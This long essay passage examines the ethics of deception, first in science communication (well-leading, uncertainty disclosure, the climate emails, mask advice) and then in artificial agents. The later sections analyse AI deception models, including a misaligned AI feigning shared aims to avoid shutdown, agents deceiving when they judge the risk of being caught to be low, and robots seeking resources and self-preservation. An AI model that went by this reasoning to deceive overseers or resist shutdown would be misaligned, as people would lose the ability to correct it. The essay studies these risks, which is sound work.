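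The method still depends on people following the instructions. Some may refuse to say "yes" to a shameful question even when they toss heads. If one in ten of those who toss heads says "no", only 55 per cent of the sample will answer "yes", and the estimate will fall to 10 per cent, which is as far from the truth as the direct survey's estimate.

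## Surveys and public cases: misleading people so that they trust reliable science

Researchers who deceive volunteers hope to learn from them, whereas scientists who address the public already have the information but may not be believed. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent, because these habits can lead people to reject well-founded claims.

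### John's argument

Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out John's reasoning before criticising it. Most laypeople cannot check scientific claims themselves. When they accept one from a body such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), they rely on two premises. The sociological premise is that scientific institutions work well enough that, when scientists assert something, the best explanation is that it meets their standards of evidence. The epistemological premise is that claims that meet those standards deserve belief. Climate sceptics usually accept the second premise but deny the first, because they suspect that money or politics explains what climate scientists say.

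John adds that many people have a false picture of good science. They may think, for example, that a good scientist never clings to a theory, although a new theory often needs stubborn supporters before anyone can gather enough evidence for it. Someone with this picture who sees scientists at work may conclude that the institution has failed, and so reject a claim that meets its standards. John compares science to a sausage factory, whose sales may not benefit from publicity about what happens inside. Openness might correct the false picture in the long run, but opponents of climate policy can exploit it in the short run.

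His case against sincerity is simpler. An IPCC spokesperson can properly announce a consensus that she doubts, much as Dang and Bright's scientist can publish a conclusion she doesn't believe. And if the spokesperson believes a result that nobody has reviewed yet, she should not announce it.

John's argument about honesty comes closest to recommending deception. He accepts honesty about uncertainty as the default, but thinks institutions should aim to say what will get people to believe what it is in their epistemic interest to believe. Policymakers might ignore a hedged estimate of future warming but accept a spuriously precise one. John calls this kind of communication "well-leading", as opposed to misleading. In his artificial example, a shepherd who sees one wolf shouts that a pack is attacking, so that the townsfolk will come running. They correctly believe that the sheep are in danger,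 but wrongly believe that there are several wolves. John would still forbid "wishful speaking", which means asserting poorly established claims for some purpose other than true belief.

Like Alice with her exam mark, an institution that well-leads must be right about the main question, and the falsehood must matter less than the truth it supports. The institution must also be right that candour would have failed.

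### Replies to John

Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, grants that people who misunderstand an activity may misjudge it when they see it up close. He cites an economist's argument that pension funds get worse results when they make fund managers explain their strategies, because the managers then do what the client thinks is sensible. But he rejects John's assumption that the audience already trusts the experts. Well-leading can't work if the experts admit to it, and it is likely to do harm where people already suspect them, as they do in the climate debate.

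Moore also argues that laypeople rely on others to help them judge experts. These "trust proxies", such as journalists, campaign groups or members of a parliamentary inquiry, have time to learn what normal scientific practice looks like, but they can only do so if scientists let them see it. Moore thinks that outside criticism, such as AIDS activists' challenges to the way researchers ran clinical trials, can also lead to better research. An institution that conceals its doubts loses such corrections, which matter to anyone who wants true beliefs.

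Figdor argues that John's two premises are incomplete because people choose among many sources. They also need a priority premise, that they should rank scientific institutions and standards above the alternatives. Someone may accept that the IPCC follows good standards and still defer to a church or a television channel. Figdor therefore doubts that a false picture of science is what makes trust fragile. If people had no other sources, they would keep trusting scientists after learning how science works, just as people with nothing else to eat would keep eating sausages after visiting the factory. Scientists now have competitors, and openness may help them win back the deference they once took for granted.

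Figdor also applies John's rule against wishful speaking to well-leading. John objects that wishful speakers treat people's beliefs as mere means, and Figdor thinks the shepherd does the same. This is a moral objection, but she also observes that the shepherd really wants to save the sheep. If so, his real aim is not to give the townsfolk accurate beliefs.

In *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, Kelsall (2020) rejects John's conclusion that there is no basic duty. Kelsall holds that expert authorities' positions of public trust give them strong obligations to be open, honest and transparent. Such obligations could make well-leading wrong even where it worked. *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* reports Kristen Intemann's more moderate view that the arguments against transparency are reasons to qualify the norm but not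 to abandon it.

### Trust and accuracy

John wants people to trust reliable science, a goal easily confused with increasing trust in general. Suppose that a source answers yes-or-no questions, and that a listener gives each of its answers the same credence. By the earlier formula for an expected Brier score, he does best when that credence matches the share of answers the source gets right. If the source is right 90 per cent of the time, raising his trust from 0.6 to 0.9 improves his expected score from 0.18 to 0.09. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, the same increase worsens his score from 0.24 to 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get by ignoring the source and staying at 0.5.

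Trust can also change when reliability has not. Hyde (2026), in *Political polarization of trust in science*, describes a study finding that conservatives' trust in science fell and liberals' trust rose after the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The endorsement had not changed the quality of any experiment. Trinity College Dublin's *Why do some people who trust in science also believe in scientific conspiracy theories?* suggests that people often trust outward signs of science, such as charts, credentials and very precise numbers. In 2025 an Italian chemist and a radar researcher used satellite data to claim that a hidden city lies up to two kilometres below the Khafre pyramid. Giving people a spuriously precise climate estimate would teach them to respond to the same signs.

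Trusting people also do not necessarily believe more. In three preregistered studies, *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* found no evidence that people who were generally more trusting were more likely to judge ambiguous statements true. A survey that measures only trust therefore does not show what people believe or whether they are right.

### Good news and bad news

Hyde (2025), in *Lying increases trust in science*, argues that whether openness raises or lowers trust depends on what scientists are open about. Good news, such as strong results or funding from outside industry, raises trust, while bad news, such as conflicts of interest or failed experiments, lowers it. Hyde rejects the apparent solution of making sure that there is only good news to report, which might require lying. People lose trust when science falls short of their expectations, which he thinks are too high, so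 he proposes teaching them that scientists are fallible and that honest research is uncertain. In an article for Bangor University, he adds that lying works only if no one finds out, and that the truth usually comes out.

In a press release titled *Lying increases trust in science, new study finds*, the university said that the study had "revealed" these effects. But Hyde's paper is a philosophical analysis of other people's findings, and the main ones concern openness rather than what happens when scientists lie.

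One of Hyde's chief examples is an American law that made drug and device companies report their payments to doctors. He describes it as requiring doctors to tell their patients, but the companies reported the payments to the government, which published them on a website from September 2014. Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, surveyed the same people just before the website published the payments and again two years later. They analysed 1,388 adults who had kept the same doctor. The comparison group was the 144 who lived in Massachusetts, Minnesota or Vermont, which had already published such payments.

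| Trust in | Average score before release in the other states (scale of 5 to 25) | Change relative to the comparison states |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own doctor | 20.5 | −0.56 |
| The medical profession | 15.3 | −0.35 |

Trust in people's own doctors fell by about 2.7 per cent. Both changes were statistically significant nationally, though the estimates were less certain when Kanter and colleagues compared neighbouring states. They also could not rule out that something else had affected the two groups of states differently between 2014 and 2016.

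Only about 3 per cent of respondents knew whether their own doctor had taken money. Most people who heard about the payments probably did so through the news, which concentrated on a few doctors who received very large sums, although the median doctor in the 2015 data received $201. Kanter and colleagues suggest that this coverage made people distrust doctors in general, including those who had taken nothing. Trusting a doctor less might make a patient more accurate if the money had affected that doctor's judgement, but would probably make the patient less accurate if the doctor had taken none. Concealing all the payments would keep patients from wrongly distrusting doctors who took nothing, but it would also leave them trusting affected doctors too much. Telling patients which doctors took money, how much and what for could reduce both errors. The few people who knew that their own doctor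 had taken nothing trusted that doctor 1.56 points more than people who didn't know either way.

Other findings fit Hyde's distinction less well. In *Patients might distrust honest doctors* (2026), he notes that some patients take a doctor's conflict of interest as a sign of expertise and trust the doctor more. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that researchers seemed more trustworthy when they criticised their own work and said that they intended to reform. Both are disclosures of bad news. The distinction would no longer predict anything if we reclassified them as good news because people responded well. Hyde's remedy is a better understanding of science, but he admits that there is little evidence yet for his model of how this would bring trust into line with reliability.

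### Stating uncertainty openly

Experts can misjudge how people will react to the truth. Moore recalls a survey published in 1961 in which about 90 per cent of doctors said they would choose not to tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis. Some would withhold it because they feared suicides, but there was no good evidence for that fear. John's claim that admitting uncertainty undermines belief is also a prediction about how people will react, and many experiments have now tested part of it.

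In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) report five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. They added uncertainty to news-style texts about subjects such as climate change and immigration, either in words or as a range of numbers. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes a later study of more than 10,000 people in 12 countries, which found a similar difference for COVID statistics. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figures but not in the source, while saying only that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both.

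The broadest evidence comes from Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), who combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. The effect was not significant in 23 of the studies, and the overall result was the same in the seven studies without major design flaws. Most of the studies used invented communicators, so they may not predict how people respond to an agency they already know and perhaps dislike.

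The effect of admitting uncertainty may depend on the kind of uncertainty. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations, whereas disclosing disagreement among experts slightly reduced it, by 0.12. Prior beliefs may matter too. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), Dries and colleagues hypothesized that stating uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence supports what a person already thinks. Van der Bles and colleagues, however, found that prior beliefs did not change how people responded to uncertainty.

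Hyde cites *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that honesty about uncertainty breeds distrust. Its three experiments, with 6,489 people, concerned the quality of scientific evidence. When an infographic about eye protection against COVID indicated that the evidence was weak, people found the information less trustworthy. In the randomised trials of *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, in Norway and the United States, stating the uncertainty also made people less likely to say that they would wear glasses as protection. But people ought to have less confidence in a claim when the evidence for it is weak. So although an official who wanted everyone to wear glasses would count these results against candour, they might count in its favour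 if the aim were accurate beliefs.

### When a confident claim turns out to be wrong

Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes* (2024), tested how trust changes when a health statement turns out to be wrong. They showed 800 people an invented statement from a public health authority that a new COVID vaccine, CraVAX, had no link with inflammation of the heart muscle. One version expressed no uncertainty. Another said that the finding was uncertain without explaining why, and two more gave a reason, either that few people had received the vaccine so far or that patients' outcomes were hard to track. Everyone then read new evidence that the statement was wrong. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that stating uncertainty at the start reduced the loss of trust, and that explaining it did not seem to do any harm.

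*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* summarises an experiment by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues that had a similar result. British participants read an announcement about a COVID vaccine that expressed either certainty or uncertainty, then learned that the vaccine worked less well than the announcement had suggested. Those who had read the certain version lost more trust in the government's representative and became less willing to have the vaccine.

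In both experiments, people discovered that a confident claim was mistaken, but not that the authority had privately doubted it. Discovering that the authority had hidden its doubt might well do more damage, because it would give people a reason to question the authority's honesty as well as its knowledge, but neither experiment measured this.

A loss of trust carries over to later announcements, so even a small risk of exposure matters. Suppose that an agency is right 90 per cent of the time, and that the public gives its announcements a credence of 0.7 when the agency admits uncertainty and 0.9 when it hides it. Hiding uncertainty once improves the public's expected Brier score by 0.04. If exposure would then lower the public's credence to 0.5 for the next ten announcements, the expected score would be worse by 0.12 on each than if the agency had admitted uncertainty, or 1.2 in total. Hiding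 uncertainty therefore reduces expected accuracy if the chance of exposure is more than about one in thirty. If admitting uncertainty doesn't lower trust, as most of the 28 studies suggest, hiding it has no benefit.

### The climate emails

In November 2009, shortly before an international climate summit, someone published thousands of emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. John and Moore discuss the case. In the emails that Moore quotes, one scientist refuses to share data with a critic whose "aim is to try and find something wrong with it". Another email mentions a way around freedom of information requests. In a third, the writer dismisses a paper as "garbage" and promises to keep it and another out of the next IPCC report. The most famous email describes a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings,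 which had stopped following thermometer readings after about 1960.

These emails are better evidence of the scientists' motives than a public statement would be, because the scientists did not expect outsiders to read them. They suggest that the scientists distrusted their critics and thought some published work was too poor to deserve attention, but not that they privately doubted global warming. If the writer kept a paper out of the report because he believed it would mislead readers, he was trying to well-lead them. He may equally have wanted to protect his own work, or have been angry.

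Moore notes that there were eight investigations and that the emails revealed nothing like fraud. One, led by Muir Russell, accepted the scientists' honesty but criticised their lack of openness. It found one graph misleading because it came without an explanation of how the scientists had combined the tree-ring and thermometer data. A note beside the graph could have provided one.

For John, the affair shows how people with a false picture of science misread normal practice. But the public learned how climate scientists talk in private at the same time as it learned that some of them had tried to avoid scrutiny, so we can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of exposed concealment. It is also unclear how much the emails changed beliefs about the climate. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 71 per cent in April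 2008 to 57 per cent in October 2009, the month before the leak. Someone who compared opinion in 2008 with opinion in 2010 could easily blame the emails for a fall that had already happened.

### Early advice on masks

Advice on masks early in the COVID pandemic is a more familiar example of a supposed noble lie. Van Witsen writes in *Communicating risky science when the public isn’t inclined to trust* that while the science was unsettled, officials had to choose between stressing the uncertainty, which might confuse people, and playing it down, which might cause distrust when the science changed.

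In February 2020 the American surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said masks did not protect the general public from the coronavirus, and that a shortage would put health workers at risk. In April the government began recommending cloth face coverings. In June Anthony Fauci, the country's best-known infectious disease official, explained that officials had worried about the supply of masks for health workers. Many critics took this as an admission that the earlier advice had been a lie.

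The explanation shows that officials had a practical reason to discourage people from buying masks, but not that they believed masks worked. In a private email in February, Fauci told a former health secretary that an ordinary shop-bought mask was not very effective at keeping the virus out. This matches the public advice, so he was probably sincere on that point, though he may have sounded surer than the evidence allowed. If any official did exaggerate, the aim was probably to save masks for hospitals. The deception would then be practical, and its success would depend on how many masks it saved, not on whether it made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

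The effect of the mask episode on later belief is unknown. Between February and June, researchers learned more about how people without symptoms spread the virus, mask supplies changed, and masks became a political symbol. Someone who distrusted health officials in June may have lost trust because the advice had changed or because of Fauci's explanation, or may have distrusted them all along. Researchers could ask people which of these was true, but people often don't know what changed their minds, and those who already distrusted officials would be the most likely to blame the mask episode.

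## Designing artificial agents that can decide whether to deceive

The designer of a simple artificial agent can write down what it believes and wants and then work out when it would deceive, whereas outsiders can only guess what officials privately believed about masks. Nobody writes down a large language model's beliefs in this way, but the simpler designs show what deception requires and which goals lead to it.

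### What a deceiver has to represent

In *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, Fowler, Thieme and Licato imagine a robot that guards a school's research lab, carries the key and has instructions to avoid conflict. A student who wants to steal something pretends to be a friend of a lab member and asks to come in. A blunt refusal might make the student violent or more cunning, so the robot says that it no longer has the key.

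To choose this lie, the robot needs a record of its own belief that it has the key, a model of what the student believes, and a forecast of how the sentence will change those beliefs and what the student will do next. Fowler and colleagues use these to test each possible lie. The robot discards any falsehood that contradicts what it thinks the student already believes, so it can't deny having a key that the student has just seen. It also discards any falsehood that the student would believe without acting as the robot wants, such as a story that would lead the student to wait for whoever had the key.

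An agent needs almost the same abilities to speak honestly as to deceive. To explain the atom well, a teacher needs some idea of what the pupils already think and how they will interpret the next sentence. In *Toward a Theory of Honesty and Trust Among Communicating Autonomous Agents* (1993), Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee describe agents that choose all their messages, honest or dishonest, by expected utility, without assuming that a message must be true or that the hearer will believe it. The sender predicts what the hearer will do after each possible message, compares the results with staying silent, and sends whichever message has the best expected result.

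The hearer can model the sender too. A student who knows that the robot has orders to avoid conflict may suspect that the missing key is an excuse, and the robot may foresee this suspicion. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's agents can reason this way through several levels. In some of their examples, a message is still worth sending even though the hearer may not believe it, while in others the chance of disbelief makes communication useless.

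An agent can deceive through its movements, without using language. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, designed agents that hide where they are going. Their method predicts which goal an observer will infer from the agent's movements, then computes a strategy that misleads the observer while meeting set requirements on the agent's behaviour. They tested it in user studies and on the streets of Manhattan, using real travel times.

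Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell argue in *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017) that social robots need to be able to deceive. Malicious people can easily manipulate a robot that can't recognise deceptive speech. Robots will also have to produce such speech, they argue, because white lies and similar evasions help people get along. Both abilities require a model of other minds. A deceiver also needs what they call an ulterior motive, meaning a goal that takes priority over the ordinary norms of conversation, such as telling the truth. They think ethical assessment should focus on this motive rather than on whether each sentence is true.

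The argument about recognising deception is stronger than the argument about producing it, since a robot asked about an ugly haircut could change the subject instead of lying. But a robot that can work out why someone would lie to it already has most of what it needs to lie, so a designer can't easily remove its ability to lie while keeping its ability to recognise lies. Whether it lies then depends on its goals and on any rules that limit how it pursues them.

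### Logics of lying

*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) presents a logic that treats an announcement as an operation that changes what people believe. An announcement is truthful if the speaker believes it, a lie if she believes it is false, and a bluff if she is uncertain. A truthful announcement can be false if the speaker is mistaken. The logic leaves out the speaker's intentions, but it distinguishes between kinds of listener, since the same lie can affect them differently. One believes everything, even if his beliefs then contradict each other. Another rejects whatever conflicts with his existing beliefs, and a third gives up old beliefs that conflict with the new one.

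Van Ditmarsch applies the logic to a riddle in which a lie helps the liar learn something. Anne and Bill each hear a whole number, and both know that the numbers are one apart. Anne has 2, so she thinks Bill has 1 or 3. Bill has 3, so he thinks Anne has 2 or 4.

1. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number. This rules out her having 0, because she would then have known that he had 1.
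2. Bill lies and says that he knows Anne's number.
3. Anne believes him. If he had 3, he couldn't yet tell whether she had 2 or 4. If he had 1, he could tell that she had 2, because she has ruled out 0. She concludes that he has 1 and says that she knows his number.
4. Bill works out that she has 2. With 4, she would have thought that he had 3 or 5, and neither number would have let him know hers.

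Bill now knows Anne's number, so what he said has become true, but his lie has left Anne certain of a falsehood. The lie gained him nothing, because he could have learned her number just as quickly by telling the truth. If he had said at step 2 that he didn't know her number, she would have ruled out 1 and correctly concluded that he had 3. She would again have said that she knew his number, and he would again have worked out hers.

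Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016), in *True Lies*, study false statements that become true when someone announces them. One simple form is "either *p* is true or you believe *p*". Suppose it is dry outside, and someone with no opinion about the weather hears "either it is raining or you believe it is". The statement is false. If she accepts it, she notices that she doesn't believe it is raining and concludes that it must be. She now believes it is raining, which makes the statement true, but her belief is wrong. If her credence in rain was 0.5, her Brier penalty rises from 0.25 to 1.

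In another of their examples, the lie changes the facts. Mei wants Yingtai and Shanbo to come to her party. Each will come only if they believe the other will, and at first neither intends to. Mei privately tells each of them that the other is coming, and both change their minds. Suppose each began with a credence of 0.5 that the other would come. The lie initially raises each person's penalty from 0.25 to 1, but the penalty falls to 0 once both have decided to go.

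Mei may not need to lie, though. If she is confident her words will work, she can sincerely predict that Shanbo will come. She lies only if she says he already plans to. An artificial agent that forecasts the effects of its own messages could use the same distinction to influence people without stating anything it believes is false.

### A causal definition of deception

Logics of belief suit agents whose beliefs a designer has written down. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) offers a definition based on behaviour for agents that learn from experience. A structural causal game is a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing how they influence one another and what each agent observes. It lets a researcher ask what an agent would have done if it had known something else.

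On their definition, a signaller deceives a target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. The signaller intends to bring about the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The signaller does not believe the proposition.

On this account, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knows the proposition is true and would have acted differently if it had known the proposition was false. An agent intends to influence a decision if that influence is its reason for acting, meaning it would have acted differently if the effect had already been guaranteed.

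Their main example is a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat, and the target then decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

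In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, because the target leaves it alone. If it retreated, the target would attack and the signaller would get only 1. The target can't do better either. When it sees a defence, its credence that the signaller is strong is 0.9, so it expects 0.9 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking.

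When the signaller is weak, all three conditions hold. It defends to prevent an attack, since it would retreat and get a payoff of 3 if the target were never going to attack. The target acts as though the signaller were strong, and would have attacked had it known the truth. The signaller defends whether it is strong or not, so by the behavioural test it doesn't believe it is strong.

The definition excludes accidentally misleading someone. If a submarine correctly reports a minefield's position but noise garbles the message, the submarine misleads the receiver without intending to. A tennis umpire who mistakenly calls an out ball in doesn't deceive the player, because the umpire believes the call.

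Treating belief as all or nothing hides part of what happens in the war game. The target's credence is 0.9 both before and after it sees the signaller defend, because both types defend. The weak signaller withholds information that a retreat would have revealed, but doesn't make the target's beliefs any less accurate. The target's average Brier penalty therefore stays at 0.09 instead of falling to 0. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure of belief might be more precise, and that behaviour may not always reveal what an agent believes or intends.

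### A partner with the same payoff

In the war game, a weak signaller has a reason to deceive because the target wants to attack it. That reason may disappear if the listener wants what the speaker wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a result of this kind about a human and a robot. The robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or let the human choose between allowing the plan and switching the robot off. The human first sends a message made up of her choices between pairs of options, such as two recipes for risotto. The robot uses these choices to estimate her preferences, then tries to maximise her payoff.

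They show that an honest message is always best for the human. Suppose she values a new recipe at 6 and her usual one at 4. If the robot learns this, it makes the new recipe and she gets 6, but if she persuades it that she prefers the usual one, she gets 4. A false message leads the robot to the same choice or a worse one, much as Sobel found that no equilibrium message is damaging when two players have the same payoffs.

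The result weakens when the human is boundedly rational, which here means that random noise affects her choices. Suppose she values the new recipe at 6 and the usual one at 5, but a passing mood will lower the new one's value by 2 when she chooses. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon say in a later version, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), that if she knows this in advance, her best message is one that makes the robot underrate the new recipe. The lie serves her mood, but by her lasting tastes she gets 5 instead of 6, and the robot learns something false that may spoil later meals. Benavoli and colleagues expect her not to follow this strategy in repeated play, but they leave the proof to future work.

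The theorem is about the human's incentive to deceive the robot. The robot sends no messages in this game, so the theorem doesn't rule out that it has a reason to deceive her. If it could send messages, it might have such a reason even though it shares her goal. Suppose the robot is certain that its plan is worth 6 to her and that doing nothing is worth 4, but she picks the better option only four times in five. Letting her decide is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6, so the robot would rather act without asking. If it had to ask, it could expect to gain 0.4 by exaggerating the plan's benefits until she was sure to agree. Alice reasons the same way about Bob, but with accuracy in place of welfare.

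Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer. Suppose it thinks the plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 6 and a 30 per cent chance of being worth 0. Acting at once is worth 4.2. Letting the human decide is worth 0.7 × 5.6 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 4) = 4.88, because she will usually stop a bad plan. The robot would also lose by exaggerating, since her judgement helps only if she has accurate information. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the human is boundedly rational, a robot with no uncertainty about her preferences never defers. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that used a single best estimate of her preferences never let her decide. Uncertainty isn't always enough to make a robot defer, however.

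### When a wrong model makes deception stable

An agent with the wrong idea of its chances may deceive when it has no good reason to, and may never learn from its mistake. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, model an agent that chooses repeatedly between honesty and deception. Honesty has a certain payoff, *V*ₕ. Deception has a higher payoff, *V*ₛ, if it succeeds, and a lower one, *V*𝒻, if someone catches the agent. If the agent believes that its chance of being caught is *θ*, deception looks better when

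(1 − *θ*)*V*ₛ + *θV*𝒻 > *V*ₕ, which means *θ* < (*V*ₛ − *V*ₕ)/(*V*ₛ − *V*𝒻).

Suppose successful deception is worth 10, being caught −20 and honesty 4. Deception then looks better than honesty to an agent that believes its chance of being caught is below (10 − 4)/(10 + 20) = 0.2. If the real chance is 0.5, deception is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 on average, compared with 4 for honesty.

An agent that learns from experience would normally stop. But Xu and colleagues assume that an agent can hold only a limited range of beliefs about the risk, because its model of the world is too simple or its starting assumptions are too rigid. The outcome then depends on which beliefs that range includes.

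| Beliefs the agent can hold about its chance of being caught | What happens if the real chance is 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | It always deceives |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | It can settle on honesty, but deception can return |
| 0.3 to 1 | It is always honest |

The first agent is in the trap. People catch it half the time, so it raises its estimate of the risk as far as it can, to 0.1. At that estimate deception still seems to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so deceiving remains its best response given its beliefs, and the evidence it gets by deceiving never moves those beliefs past the threshold. The second agent can learn the real risk by deceiving, and then has a reason to stop. But while it is honest, it gets no new evidence about detection, so it may keep an optimistic belief without testing it.

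Xu and colleagues conclude that deception depends on the agent's beliefs and not on the size of the penalty. They are right that beliefs explain the trap, since catching the first agent more often wouldn't change its behaviour. But the threshold depends on the penalty. If the payoff for being caught were −60 instead of −20, the threshold would fall to 6/70, or about 0.086. The first agent could then learn to be honest, because at its most pessimistic estimate of 0.1, deception would seem to be worth only 3. Their own experiment used payoffs of 100, −100 and 10, which give a threshold of 0.45, and prompts that gave language models each kind of belief.

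One proposed remedy is to build agents that can't believe the risk of being caught is low. The third agent in the table is honest even if nobody is checking. But if the real chance of being caught is 0.05, this agent is honest only because it overestimates that chance. A designer who chose this remedy would be giving the agent a false belief to keep it from deceiving others. If the agent later corrected its mistake, it would lose its reason for honesty.

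The model therefore only partly supports the hope that more accurate agents will be more honest. Accuracy would free the first agent from the trap if the real risk is 0.5. But if the real risk is 0.1, an accurate agent would calculate that deception is worth 7 and honesty only 4.

### Does seeking the truth lead to telling it?

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without trying to change it. One part of the system would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system would have no lasting goals of its own. It would also learn to explain what people say instead of imitating it. If someone writes that a vaccine is dangerous, the system would try to explain why they wrote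 that, perhaps by their fears, and would judge separately whether the vaccine is dangerous.

In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. One planned use is a guardrail that would estimate whether another AI's proposed action is likely to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. In January 2026 Bengio told *Fortune* that he had become much more optimistic about finding a technical solution to the risks of AI.

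The case for expecting a Scientist AI to be candid depends on how it would choose its answers. It would give the answer that its theories best support, whatever the listener might do next, whereas the guard robot picks a sentence for its effect on the student. In this respect, a Scientist AI would resemble the detective in Anscombe's example rather than the shopper.

A reward for accuracy doesn't guarantee honesty. If designers score a system on its total accuracy over many questions, and its answers can affect events, it could face the same trade-off as Emily in the garden. Suppose a false answer to one question would lead people to behave so predictably that ten other questions became easy. The system would then score higher overall by misleading whoever asked the first. To remove this incentive, designers have to score each answer against the facts without rewarding the system for what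 the answer causes.

Other developers also name truth-seeking as an aim for systems that act. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated goal of understanding the universe, and has called for an AI that seeks the truth as far as possible. He argued that such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. Even if he is right, an interest in people gives the AI no reason to be candid with them, since the psychologists in London were also interested in people and deceived their volunteers in order to study them.

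A system can also report accurately without informing anyone. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) adapts an example from the researcher Paul Christiano in which an AI monitors a diamond in a vault. The AI can report the diamond's location in coordinates too precise for the human to understand, or say whether the diamond is there. It gets a reward of 1 for the coordinates and 0 for the plain answer, so it always gives the coordinates. The human can then only guess whether the diamond is there, and is right half the time.

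Ward and colleagues say this AI has an incentive to deceive, using an earlier definition that doesn't require intent. On the narrower definition used here it doesn't deceive, because it neither intends the human's ignorance nor benefits from it. But its reward for accuracy gives it no reason to make itself understood. Suppose the designers added a reward of *w* whenever the human guessed correctly. The coordinates would then be worth 1 + 0.5*w* and the plain answer *w*, so the AI would give the plain answer only if *w* were more than 2. If it could give both answers, any positive *w* would be enough to make it include the plain one.

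The stronger case against relying on truth-seeking concerns resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that agents with very different goals will want resources and will try to preserve themselves, because both help with almost any goal. On self-preservation, Benavoli and colleagues quote Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that wants knowledge can use computers, laboratories, data and time. People control all of these, and the agent may be able to get more of them by deceiving those people.

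Another game from Ward and colleagues' 2022 paper shows how this could happen. An AI is equally likely to share a human's aims or not, and only the AI knows which. It gets 10 if the human leaves it running and −10 if she shuts it down. It also gets 1 for behaving as it prefers and −1 for doing the opposite, and it prefers to help only if it shares her aims. In equilibrium both kinds of AI help, so she learns nothing from their behaviour and leaves them running. An AI with other aims gets 10 − 1 = 9 by pretending to share hers and 1 − 10 = −9 by showing that it doesn't. The human gets 1 for the right decision about shutdown and −1 for the wrong one, so she averages 0, whereas she would get 1 if she knew whether the AI shared her aims.

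The calculation is the same whatever the AI's reason for wanting to keep running. If the 10 stands for everything the AI could discover in another year of research, it has the same reason to pretend. The threshold from *Epistemic Traps* also applies when the payoffs are units of knowledge. Suppose an agent would learn 4 units with the computing time it would get by reporting its results honestly, learn 10 by exaggerating them, and lose 20 if caught exaggerating. It would exaggerate whenever it thought the risk of being caught was below 0.2. The chemist faced the same choice about the grant, but the agent may be better at lying than she was.

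The two sides describe different designs. Bengio relies on a system without lasting goals, whose training doesn't reward it for the effects of its answers. The argument about resources applies to an agent that plans ahead, acts in the world and values what it will know later. A developer can accidentally turn the first design into the second. If a program repeatedly asked a Scientist AI which action would lead to the most discoveries and carried out each answer, the Scientist AI might sometimes truthfully answer that the program should send a funder a false report, and the program would then deceive the funder.

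Developers who want a system that can act must therefore make honesty a separate aim. One way is to make the listener's accuracy part of the agent's goal, which favours full disclosure to a listener who reasons well but still permits Alice's kind of lie to one who doesn't. Another is to prohibit deception regardless of what it would achieve. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists truth-seeking among the values it hopes they will have, but it also sets a separate and much stricter standard of honesty, under which Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive.

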